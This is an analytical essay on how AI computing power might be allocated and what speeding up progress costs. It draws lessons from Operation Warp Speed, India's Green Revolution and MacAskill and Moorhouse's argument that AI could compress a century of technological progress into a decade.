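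This is a good argument for doing research early, since discoveries make all later compute more productive. But it gives no basis for choosing between cancer and tutoring, because the model adds everyone's consumption together and doesn't account for who gets the benefits.

### Price, company policy and public allocation

A market gives compute to whoever will pay most for it. OpenAI, for example, sells priority to customers of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, who can pay twice the price for up to 2.5 times the speed. High prices discourage waste and encourage new supply, and no committee has to judge thousands of projects. But willingness to pay depends on wealth, so a company designing a slightly better sleeping pill for rich countries can outbid one working on sleeping sickness, even though the second might save far more lives.

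Much of the world's AI compute never reaches an open market because its owners decide how to use it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money went to experiments rather than the final training of models that the company released. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described dividing up the chips in 2025 as an exercise in "pain and suffering". He said senior leaders set the split between research and products, and the heads of research then divided their part among projects.

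When GPT-5 caused a surge in demand in August 2025, Altman published the order in which OpenAI would serve its users. Paying ChatGPT subscribers came first, then software developers up to the capacity OpenAI had already promised them, then better service for free users, and then new demand from developers. A free service for hundreds of millions of people is a considerable public benefit, and it also helps the company find future subscribers.

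Dedicated pledges have a weaker record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 the team broke up, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Friar's 2026 essay bases investment on user growth, business commitments, revenue, how fully the company uses its machines, and technical progress. These measures are sensible for a business, but a cause that brings in no money would score poorly on all of them.

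Governments can instead allocate compute by merit. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives researchers up to 60% of the time on the department's largest open supercomputers, including Frontier and Aurora. Scientists submit proposals, outside experts judge them, and winners who publish their results pay nothing. This lets projects with no commercial value compete. But the process takes months, favours people who write good proposals, and allocates very little compute by industry standards. Frontier and Aurora together draw about 63 megawatts, and ten gigawatts is nearly 160 times that.

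Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. That would change who gets the income, but not necessarily what the compute is used for. If every citizen owned an equal share and most people rented theirs to the highest bidder, the compute might still go to the sleeping pill instead of neglected diseases. To put those diseases first, a government would have to reserve some capacity for them or give their researchers money to buy it. Money is usually more flexible, because a research team may need a freezer or a nurse more than another thousand chips.

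### Sunlight and waste heat

In the very long run, physics limits how much can be built. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. People use energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts, roughly one nine-thousandth of that. Solar panels turned about two-millionths of that sunlight into electricity in 2025. A larger industry would have plenty of energy, but it would have to get rid of the heat.

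Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the electricity that runs computers. At present this heat hardly affects the global climate. Data centres may use 1,000 TWh in 2030, and the heat from that would warm the planet by less than a five-thousandth of a degree. The carbon dioxide from their power plants matters far more.

Growth could change that. On a standard estimate, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or 1°C for about every 1.3 watts per square metre. Over Earth's whole surface, 1.3 watts per square metre adds up to 660 terawatts, about 33 times all the energy people use now. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would cause about 2.6°C of warming.

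If data centres grew by a constant gigawatt a week, they would take more than 12,000 years to reach the heat limit of 660 terawatts. But growth would speed up if industry could expand itself, with AI-controlled robots making more robots, chip factories and power plants. Data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, and their consumption grew by 17% that year. At that rate, they would produce 660 terawatts of heat in about 60 years. If their consumption doubled every year, it would take less than 14. Shortages of materials, land and customers would probably slow such growth long before it reached the limit.

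How much heat computing adds to the planet depends on where its energy comes from. Nuclear and fossil power release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A solar panel over dark ground adds little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. A panel over bright sand adds more. If the sand absorbs 65% of the sunlight and the panel absorbs 90%, the planet takes in an extra 25% of the sunlight, slightly more than a typical panel turns into electricity.

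Waste heat also puts the highest estimate of future compute that Restrepo cites out of reach on Earth. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Ordinary computers erase information as they work, and at room temperature the physical minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. Even perfectly efficient machines giving off 660 terawatts could erase only about 2 × 10³⁵ bits a second. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better, but nobody knows how to build them at a useful scale. With ordinary computers, 10⁵⁴ operations a second would need the power of several million suns.

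## Operation Warp Speed: the price of doing ten years' work in one

Money, like computing power, can speed up progress. In 2020 the US government paid several drug companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines at the same time, before anyone knew which would work. According to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review of the effort, vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years to get from the choice of a target to approval. The first COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months. Sceptics had pointed out that nobody had produced a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years, as the trade publication BioCentury reported.

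### From genome to authorisation

Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna, an American biotech company, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, settled the design of their vaccine two days later. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* puts the gap between that design and the first trial injection at 63 days. The full calendar for Moderna's vaccine was:

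| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Preparing the first human trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Emergency review by the FDA | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

The FDA authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech a week earlier. Amodei's figure of nine months for COVID-19 vaccines roughly matches the time between Moderna's first trial injection and the vaccine's authorisation.

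The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May, two months after Moderna's first trial began. The health and defence departments ran the programme together and aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They backed six vaccine candidates of three types. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the virus's spike protein, which trains the immune system. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike itself. The sums below are early federal commitments listed in *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022).

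| Company | Type | Commitment | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | Never |

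Nearly half of this money went to vaccines that reached Americans late or not at all. The government took more risk on some deals than on others. According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for about $2 billion, to be paid only once Pfizer had a working vaccine. Pfizer also ran its large trial without the programme's help.

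### What the companies overlapped

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because the later stages cost the most and many candidates fail. The companies in Warp Speed saved time in three main ways:

1. **They tested animals and people at the same time.** At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They relied partly on safety data from other vaccines of the same type. One company already had more than ten such studies.
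2. **They overlapped the human trials.** A vaccine normally goes through a small safety trial, a medium-sized trial and then a trial with thousands of people. By January 2021 five companies had started the largest trial, all before completing the smallest. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing data before the largest trial. This time it took three weeks.
3. **They manufactured doses before they had results.** A company that does this loses its investment if the vaccine fails, so the government took on much of the financial risk.

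All six still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands.

One shortcut may have made the vaccine shortage worse. A company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose a dose that people tolerated and had the best chance of working. If half that dose would have worked, each batch could have protected twice as many people.

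Even with the early start, production fell far short of forecasts. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, but the companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. BioCentury calls his prediction too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Too few plants could fill and seal vials, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Vaccination also became a bottleneck. By mid-January, 31 million doses had arrived, but health workers had given only 12 million of them, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*.

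### The work done before 2020

Moderna and the NIH could design a vaccine in two days because other researchers had spent decades on the hard parts. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) identifies four essential inventions: fat particles that carry mRNA into cells, modified mRNA that doesn't provoke severe inflammation, a way to turn mRNA into a vaccine for people, and knowledge of the spike protein's shape.

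The last of these began with a vaccine that failed in 1966. It was meant to protect against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections. Researchers eventually found that a protein on the virus changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and that antibodies work best against the earlier shape. They identified that shape in 2013, found its counterpart in a coronavirus in 2016, and learned that two small changes to the coronavirus protein would keep it in that shape. When the Covid-19 virus appeared, they knew where to make the changes.

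Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent $337 million on this earlier work between 1985 and 2019. That is about 1% of the $31.9 billion the government had spent on mRNA COVID-19 vaccines by March 2022. The full cost of the earlier work was higher, because the $337 million excludes private and foreign money and $5.9 billion of NIH grants that were only indirectly related. Of the $31.9 billion, 92% bought doses and 7% paid for clinical trials during the pandemic.

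### What money could not shorten

Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* quotes Slaoui on the need to separate "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". Several parts depended on the human body. Volunteers had to wait three weeks between doses of Pfizer's vaccine and four between doses of Moderna's, and then their immune systems needed time to respond.

The large trials also had to wait for people to catch the virus. Pfizer enrolled 43,548 volunteers, and its main result was based on 170 infections, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which works out to 95% protection. With half as much virus circulating, Pfizer would have needed about twice as long or twice as many volunteers. The autumn surge in infections helped the trials finish early.

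To judge safety, the FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose, instead of the six months it usually wants for a full licence. It reasoned that most side effects appear within about six weeks. Detecting very rare ones takes more people, however long the trial lasts. If a harm doesn't occur among n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Pfizer's trial vaccinated roughly 21,800 people, so it could miss any harm rarer than about one in 7,000. Severe allergic reactions to the vaccine later proved to occur about once in 90,000 doses. In April 2021 US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million doses. A trial of any practical size would probably have missed that risk.

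### Five candidates, all at once or one at a time

Speed usually costs more because nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives a simple model. If each of N independent approaches fails with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − q^N.

Suppose a programme has five vaccine candidates, each with a 30% chance of working and a cost of 1. Testing all five at once costs 5, takes one period and succeeds 83% of the time. Testing them one after another until one works gives the same chance of success, but the programme often never has to pay for the later candidates. The average cost is:

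1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ ≈ 2.8

The drawback is that the search can take up to five periods. Other schedules fall in between, and the table shows the cheapest for each deadline.

| Deadline in periods | Candidates tested in each period | Average cost | Cost of removing the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.77 | – |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2.88 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 3.09 | 0.21 |
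| 2 | 2, 3 | 3.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 1.53 |

Economists call this relationship the time-cost trade-off. Each period saved costs more than the one before, and cutting the deadline from two periods to one costs about 15 times as much as cutting it from five to four.

Whether the fastest schedule is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting. In this example, testing everything at once brings a working vaccine forward by an average of 1.1 periods, counting complete failure as no gain, and adds the cost of 2.2 candidates. This is worthwhile if having the vaccine one period sooner is worth more than about twice the cost of one candidate. The extra cost of speed also rises with the required chance of success. Scherer calculated that doing everything at once costs about 1.4 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods if a 50% chance of success is enough, but 4.3 times as much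 if the goal is 99%.

The model assumes that the candidates fail independently. All six Warp Speed vaccines used the spike protein, so a problem with that target could have made them all fail. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the target is wrong and nothing works, and a 60% chance that each candidate works if the target is right. Each candidate still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five works falls to 49%. Using three types of vaccine protected the programme against problems with manufacturing or with one technology, but not against a bad target.

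### When faster work is also worse work

Speed also costs more for reasons other than duplication. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) use the term "time compression diseconomies" for cases where getting the same result faster costs disproportionately more. For example, a company that spends a certain amount per year on research may build up more know-how than one that spends twice as much per year for half as long. Dierickx and Cool illustrate this with a British lord who tells an American that the seeding, fertilising and watering needed for a perfect lawn are easy enough, but must be kept up for five centuries.

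The effect is hard to measure because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) relied partly on managers' estimates to study how overlapping a project's stages affects its cost. Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that UK fertility clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, especially if they mainly treated complex cases. But *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated that about 88% of 459 oil and gas projects would have cost less if companies had finished them sooner, with an average saving of $6.3 million for each month cut.

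The results probably differ because some delays are useful and others are waste. A doctor learns between difficult cases, while an idle drilling crew still has to be paid. Warp Speed cut both kinds of delay. Shortening a six-month review to three weeks probably cost little, but the programme had to spend heavily to back six vaccines and start making them before the trial results were in.

### Lives saved and costs left behind

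The trials measured the vaccines' protection directly, but the number of lives saved comes from models of what would have happened without them. Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, including 1.1 million in the United States. Those figures cover all the vaccines, including Chinese ones unconnected to Warp Speed, and compare them with having no vaccine at all. The benefit of getting American vaccines sooner must be smaller. But US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $11 million, so saving 2,900 lives, about a quarter of 1% of the American estimate, would justify the entire $31.9 billion.

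The effect on output is harder to isolate, because Congress was spending trillions of dollars on relief and states were lifting restrictions at the same time. But the US economy produced about $1.75 trillion a month in 2020. If faster vaccination raised output by 1% for one month, the gain would exceed the $13 billion committed that year.

The money spent on late and unsuccessful candidates was modest compared with those gains, and much of it was sensible insurance. AstraZeneca's vaccine also became one of the most widely used in other countries.

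Warp Speed may have displaced other medical research, but the evidence is thin. According to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure to Conduct Phase 3 COVID-19*, the government built its trial network largely from existing resources, including clinics that had been testing HIV vaccines. GAO reports that some factories switched from making other products. Neither fact shows how many trials or treatments were lost, and lockdowns would have interrupted many trials anyway.

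The unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines is well documented. *How Did We Get Here* reports that by February 2021 Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 people, while Pakistan, Bolivia and several other countries had given fewer than 0.1. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, tried to pay for production in advance but didn't get the $6.4 billion it needed for this before the end of 2020, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID-19*. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Rich countries' advance orders put their own citizens first, but also paid for factories that later supplied other countries. The US government alone bought a billion Pfizer doses to donate.

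The effect of speed on public trust is the most uncertain. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, and most people worried more about approval coming too fast than too slowly, but about 80% eventually got at least one dose. Measles vaccination among children starting school fell from about 95% before the pandemic to under 93% in 2023–24. The rush may have contributed, but so may school closures, vaccine mandates and politics. Dierickx and Cool use trust as an example of something people can't buy and have to build through a history of honest dealing.

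### Where cheap thinking would have helped

Faster design would have saved Moderna almost no time, since design took two of its 342 days. Even if AI had also made the FDA's final review instant, Moderna would have finished 20 days sooner, a saving of 6%. AI could also have shortened the planning and data analysis between trials, but not the wait between doses or the wait for participants to become infected. Amodei's forecast for AI-designed drugs has the same problem.

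The largest saving would probably come from choosing better candidates. If AI raised each candidate's chance of success from 30% to 60%, testing two at once would give an 84% chance that at least one worked. That is about the same chance as testing five candidates at 30% each, at a cost of 2 instead of 5. Nobody has shown that AI can predict success in human trials that well. If companies all relied on the same model to choose, they might also all make the same mistake.

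After a vaccine is launched, AI might spot a rare side effect in medical records sooner, but only once enough people have been vaccinated for the harm to appear. AI could also help plan the supply chain, though someone would still have to make the vials and decide which country gets them first.

AI may be more useful before the next pandemic, when researchers could use it to study other families of viruses and prepare vaccine designs, as they did for coronaviruses. They would still need laboratories and early trials to test those designs, and governments don't reliably pay for that work. *Maintaining Warp Speed*, a later assessment, criticises the programme as temporary, reactive and limited to COVID-19. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, more than the $337 million in research funding that Lalani and colleagues traced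 over the 35 years before the pandemic.

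## The Green Revolution in India: fast gains and slow institutions

The Green Revolution spread high-yielding grain through much of Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. Its sixty-year record shows what rapid change does over several decades, which Operation Warp Speed is too recent to show. New varieties covered about 10% of the wheat land in northern India in the late 1960s and 81% ten years later, according to *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020). New rice varieties spread just as fast there. Water law, electricity pricing and land ownership changed much more slowly, and the state of Punjab, which gained early, still pumps about 50% more groundwater each year than it can sustain.

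### Seed, fertiliser, water and a guaranteed price

The new wheat came from Mexico, where the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug led a programme funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. The new rice came from the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. Traditional wheat and rice plants grow tall and, when heavily fertilised, topple under the weight of their grain. Breeders crossed them with dwarf plants to produce varieties with short, stiff stems that stay upright.

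The seeds therefore needed fertiliser to reach their potential yield, and the fertiliser needed reliable water to work. Northern India already had canals from the colonial period, and farmers added tube wells, which are pipes sunk into water-bearing ground and fitted with a pump. The government promised to buy wheat and rice at a minimum support price, so that low prices after a large harvest would not ruin farmers who had borrowed to pay for seeds, fertiliser and wells.

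Food came first because India was short of it. The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and India imported about 10 million tonnes of grain in 1966, much of it American food aid. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) also describes a Cold War motive, because the United States feared that rural poverty would lead to revolutions in Asia and Latin America.

Wheat and rice were also tractable, because breeders in rich countries had been improving them for decades. Moderna's vaccine design similarly depended on earlier research. High-yielding sorghum and millet, which matter more in Africa, did not arrive until the 1980s.

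### What a ten-year delay would have cost

To estimate the gains, Gollin and colleagues first compare crops within each of 90 developing countries, before and after breeders released a high-yielding variety of each. Comparing crops in the same country and year removes the effects of weather and general modernisation. They then use the mix of crops each country grew before the Green Revolution to predict how much it would gain, and test whether countries with larger predicted gains became richer.

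"Two Blades of Grass" (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that the new varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and they would have lost about $83 trillion in GDP by then. They would also have had 223 million more people, because higher yields led to lower birth rates. Farmers would probably have used more land.

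These figures probably include some effects of policy, because the method can't fully separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of subsidies that governments gave only to wheat and rice. GDP also includes the grain that farmers grow with pumped groundwater but doesn't subtract the water they remove. Still, the estimated gain is so large that even a much smaller one would be a strong argument against a ten-year delay.

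The evidence on infant deaths is more direct. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared Indian children born in the same district in different years, and then children of the same mother. Babies were more likely to survive if born when more of the local farmland was planted with the new varieties. A typical difference in that share (one standard deviation) cut infant mortality by 0.5 percentage points, or about one death in 20. The effect was larger for rural and low-caste children and smaller for girls. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge they had no clean natural experiment, so other investments in the same districts could explain part of the result.

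UC San Diego's *Green revolution saved over 100 million infant lives in developing world* reports that a wider study found a similar pattern among 600,000 children in 37 countries, with infant mortality falling by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points.

Fertiliser in drinking water had the opposite effect. IGC's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* describes research showing that babies were more likely to die in their first month if their mothers had been exposed to fertiliser chemicals just after conception. The estimate by Bharadwaj and colleagues is of the net effect, which already includes this harm.

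### Punjab's falling water table

Punjab's average water table fell from 4.82 metres below the ground in 1973 to 14.55 metres in 2016, or about 23 centimetres a year, according to India Water Portal's *Impact of agricultural subsidies on groundwater stress in India*. PANJ Foundation's *Groundwater Governance in Punjab* (2024) reports that the share of the state where water lay more than ten metres down rose from 14.8% in 1989 to 68% by 2019.

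Depth matters because a pump at ground level lifts water by suction, which in practice stops working at about eight metres. Beyond that, a farmer needs a more expensive submersible pump and often a deeper well. The economist Sheetal Sekhri found in 2014 that poverty in Indian villages rose by about 11% when groundwater fell below this limit.

Punjab pumped 26.32 billion cubic metres of groundwater in 2025–26, 152% of the amount it could sustainably take, according to Down To Earth's *Punjab’s groundwater crisis*. PANJ Foundation gives 164% for 2023. The ratio fell because officials raised their estimate of the sustainable supply. Pumping didn't fall in the most recent year, since official figures for 2025, quoted in NDTV's *Punjab’s farmers dig deeper as groundwater levels keep falling*, put it at 26.27 billion cubic metres.

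### What the seeds caused and what policy caused

The new seeds made reliable irrigation much more valuable, so farmers would have drilled more wells under almost any policy. But they didn't have to grow so much rice in Punjab, a fairly dry state, where the area under rice grew from about 0.23 million hectares in 1960–61 to 2.6 million in 2000–01. According to research reported by The Hindu, a kilogram of rice takes three times as much irrigation water in Punjab as in Bihar, a wetter state in the east.

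The guaranteed price explains much of that choice. *The role of farm subsidies in changing India's water footprint* (Chatterjee, Lamba and Zaveri, 2024) estimates that government rice purchases could account for at least half of the fall in Punjab's water table over 34 years. It also finds that the share of dry wells in Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, rose by 5.3 percentage points after the state expanded its wheat purchases in the late 2000s. The new seeds had arrived decades earlier, so the buying policy is the more likely cause.

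Electricity policy made pumping cheap. Most farm pumps in the 1960s had meters, but Punjab began trying flat rates in 1968 and made farm power free in the late 1990s, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Explained*. Under either policy, an extra hour of pumping costs the farmer nothing. The Easements Act of 1882 also lets landowners pump almost as much groundwater as they like from under their own land.

Charging for power might not be enough to fix this. Badiani and Jessoe, in *Electricity Prices, Groundwater and Agriculture*, estimate that a 10% rise in the price of electricity cuts groundwater use by only about 1.8%. Indian farmers pay, on average, roughly 15% of the cost of their power. If they had to pay all of it, and the same relationship held for such a large increase, pumping would fall by about 29%. Punjab needs a cut of 34%, though the estimate is only a rough guide there because its farmers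 currently pay nothing.

Excess fertiliser and straw burning both cause pollution. The new varieties respond well to nitrogen, and India's heavy subsidy for urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, encourages farmers to use too much. Punjab's farmers also burn rice straw to clear their fields quickly for wheat. In 2009 the state banned early rice planting to save water. The ban helped, but it also delayed the harvest and made air pollution worse, because farmers now burn the straw in a season when cool, still air traps the smoke.

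Farmers replaced many local varieties of wheat and rice with a few uniform new ones. Gene banks preserve many of the old varieties, but farmers no longer grow and adapt them. Guaranteed prices also drove out other crops. In Punjab, the area planted with pulses, such as lentils and chickpeas, fell from about 0.9 million hectares in 1960–61 to 0.05 million in 2000–01. Across India, people had more grain, but the supply of pulses, an important source of protein, fell from 69 grams per person per day in 1961 to about 30 in 2001.

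### Who was left out

Eastern India gained much later. In the early years the new varieties covered only about a quarter of its rice land, because farmers there relied on rain and the first varieties suited irrigated fields. The north-west also had heavily subsidised electricity for pumping, while eastern farmers used diesel pumps without a subsidy, according to *The role of irrigation in changing wheat yields and heat sensitivity*. The subsidies went mainly to the region where extra pumping now does the most damage.

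The effect of farm size is less clear. Small farmers could use the seeds as well as large ones, because the varieties were public and farmers could save grain to plant the next year. The large benefit to low-caste children also suggests that the gains reached poor families. But wells and fertiliser cost money, and free power doesn't help a farmer without a pump. *Groundwater, Energy, and Poverty* (Balasubramanya, 2026) describes how many poorer farmers buy water from neighbours who own wells. As the water table falls, fewer farmers can afford to drill, so more depend on other farmers' wells.

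### Repairable mistakes or a lasting trap

Defenders of the Green Revolution can accept all of these harms and still conclude that speed was right, because governments can change a subsidy but could not have reversed the deaths of children during a slower rollout. Free power in Punjab also came three decades after the seeds, so haste in the 1960s can't fully explain that policy.

Some evidence suggests that repair is technically possible. *Solving groundwater depletion in India while achieving food security* uses a model to show that the government could end the depletion and still buy enough grain if it bought from different regions. Farmers can also pump less water without harvesting less. Punjab began a scheme in 2018 that pays farmers for electricity they don't use. Mitra, Balasubramanya and Brouwer (2023), in *Can cash incentives modify groundwater pumping behaviors?*, found that the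 payments, together with daytime power, could cut electricity use and irrigation hours by 7.5% to 30% without affecting rice yields. A randomised trial in Gujarat, a western state, also reduced pumping without hurting yields, according to J-PAL's *Price Incentives for Groundwater Conservation in India*.

Critics reply that these policies have been easy to design and very hard to change. In Down To Earth's *India’s hidden water subsidy is collapsing*, the argument is that India tied its food security to wheat, rice and cheap pumping, and farmers responded rationally. The arrangement then strengthened itself:

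1. The seeds and the guaranteed price made a well a good investment.
2. Millions of farmers bought pumps and came to depend on cheap power.
3. The water table fell, so each litre took more energy to lift. At 14.55 metres it takes about three times as much as at 4.82 metres.
4. Farmers therefore had more to lose if the subsidy ended, and more reason to vote against anyone who tried to end it.

Punjab began charging farmers for electricity again in the early 2000s, then stopped under political pressure. In 2020 India's parliament passed laws to loosen controls on farm markets. Farmers, many from Punjab, feared that the government would stop buying their grain and camped outside Delhi for a year until it repealed the laws. In 2023 Punjab began charging industry for groundwater but exempted farming, which uses 95% of the state's groundwater.

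Punjab plans to spend 77 billion rupees on farm electricity in 2026–27, almost as much as the 78 billion it plans to spend on health, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Punjab Budget Analysis 2026-27*. Even the popular reforms have struggled. ThePrint found that few farmers had joined the scheme that pays them for unused electricity, and that some had not been paid.

Limiting the hours of supply has worked better than charging for power. Gujarat put farms on separate power lines in the 2000s and gave them about eight reliable hours a day. NCAER's *India cannot resolve its food challenge without fixing how it uses water* credits the reform with a 20% drop in groundwater use, although good rains and many new small dams also helped. In 2018, Telangana instead gave farms power around the clock. Kumar, Gupta and Somanathan (2026) estimate in *Removing rationing* that the farms' electricity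 use rose by 53% within two years.

Both readings are partly right, but about different decisions. The harm from delay was a good reason to release the seeds quickly, but not to remove the meters or promise to buy rice from a dry state indefinitely. India could have spread the seeds just as fast while keeping meters on the pumps and setting a date to review the guaranteed price. A review in the 1970s might also have failed, but farmers would have had less invested in the system then than they did later.

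### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the new seeds, cheap cognitive labour increases demand for whatever people need to use alongside it. If nobody charges for that input or limits its use, people can exhaust it. In Punjab the input was groundwater. With AI it could be expert reviewers' time, places in the queue for drug approval, or the electricity and water that data centres use. Early users may also come to depend on favourable terms and defend them after the original reason for them has gone. India still guarantees the price of rice even though it now exports a large surplus.

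Ownership is a major difference between the new seeds and AI. Farmers could save the seeds and share them with neighbours, while most people rent the best AI from a few companies that can raise the price or withdraw it. Models that anyone can download are more like seeds, but they still need expensive chips. AI can also spread faster. Even in northern India, the new varieties took about ten growing seasons to cover most of the land, whereas a company can update software for millions of users in a day. This speed leaves less time to notice harm before people depend on the product.

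Unlike seeds, AI could also help with the repair. It might estimate how much water each farm pumps from satellite images, or work out how much compensation a farmer would need to switch from rice to maize. But economists have understood Punjab's problem for decades. To act on better analysis, the state would still need money for compensation and the support of farmers who have good reason to distrust its promises.

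## A century in a decade: which decisions cannot wait

In northern India, new seeds spread much faster than the rules on water and power adapted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to open a similar gap across most of science and politics. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, which researches the arrival of very advanced AI. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They then ask which decisions people should make before that happens, and which can wait until AI can help.

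### 1925 to 2025 in ten years

If everything people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925, the Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have come in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the government had needed to decide within 24 hours, its course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

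The danger of faster progress is that technology can accelerate while people still need the same time to read a report, argue about it and change their minds. If everything sped up equally, including how fast people think and talk, history would follow the same course and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speedup to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

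Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the FDA held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Governments also learn by making mistakes and correcting them, which is even slower. Punjab banned early rice planting about 40 years after the new seeds arrived. If technology had moved ten times faster and the state had taken just as long, the ban would have come after 400 years' worth of change.

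### How much research a century takes

To estimate how much research a century of progress needs, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, a standard equation in the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. Economists measure A by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. The two exponents represent different kinds of diminishing returns:

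- **Stepping on toes (λ):** researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as much effort makes progress only about 32 times faster.
- **Fishing out (β):** people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce by about 80%.

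Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen about 20-fold since 1930 while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. In the model, if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, technology is about 3.5 times as productive.

To fit that century into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. The paper's notes work out the research effort this takes:

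1. Because of duplication, effort has to rise 21.5-fold at the start to make progress ten times faster (10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5).
2. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then keep growing ten times as fast as usual, at 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that multiplies it by 29.
3. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times.

This figure is rough and probably low. The equation's 40% is a continuous rate, which multiplies effort by 55 in ten years and raises the total to about 1,200. If effort grows steadily, without the initial jump, it has to rise about 2,700-fold.

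The projected supply is far larger than any of these figures. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could do the same work. In 2025 they estimated that this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold and the hardware for running models was growing 2.5-fold each year.

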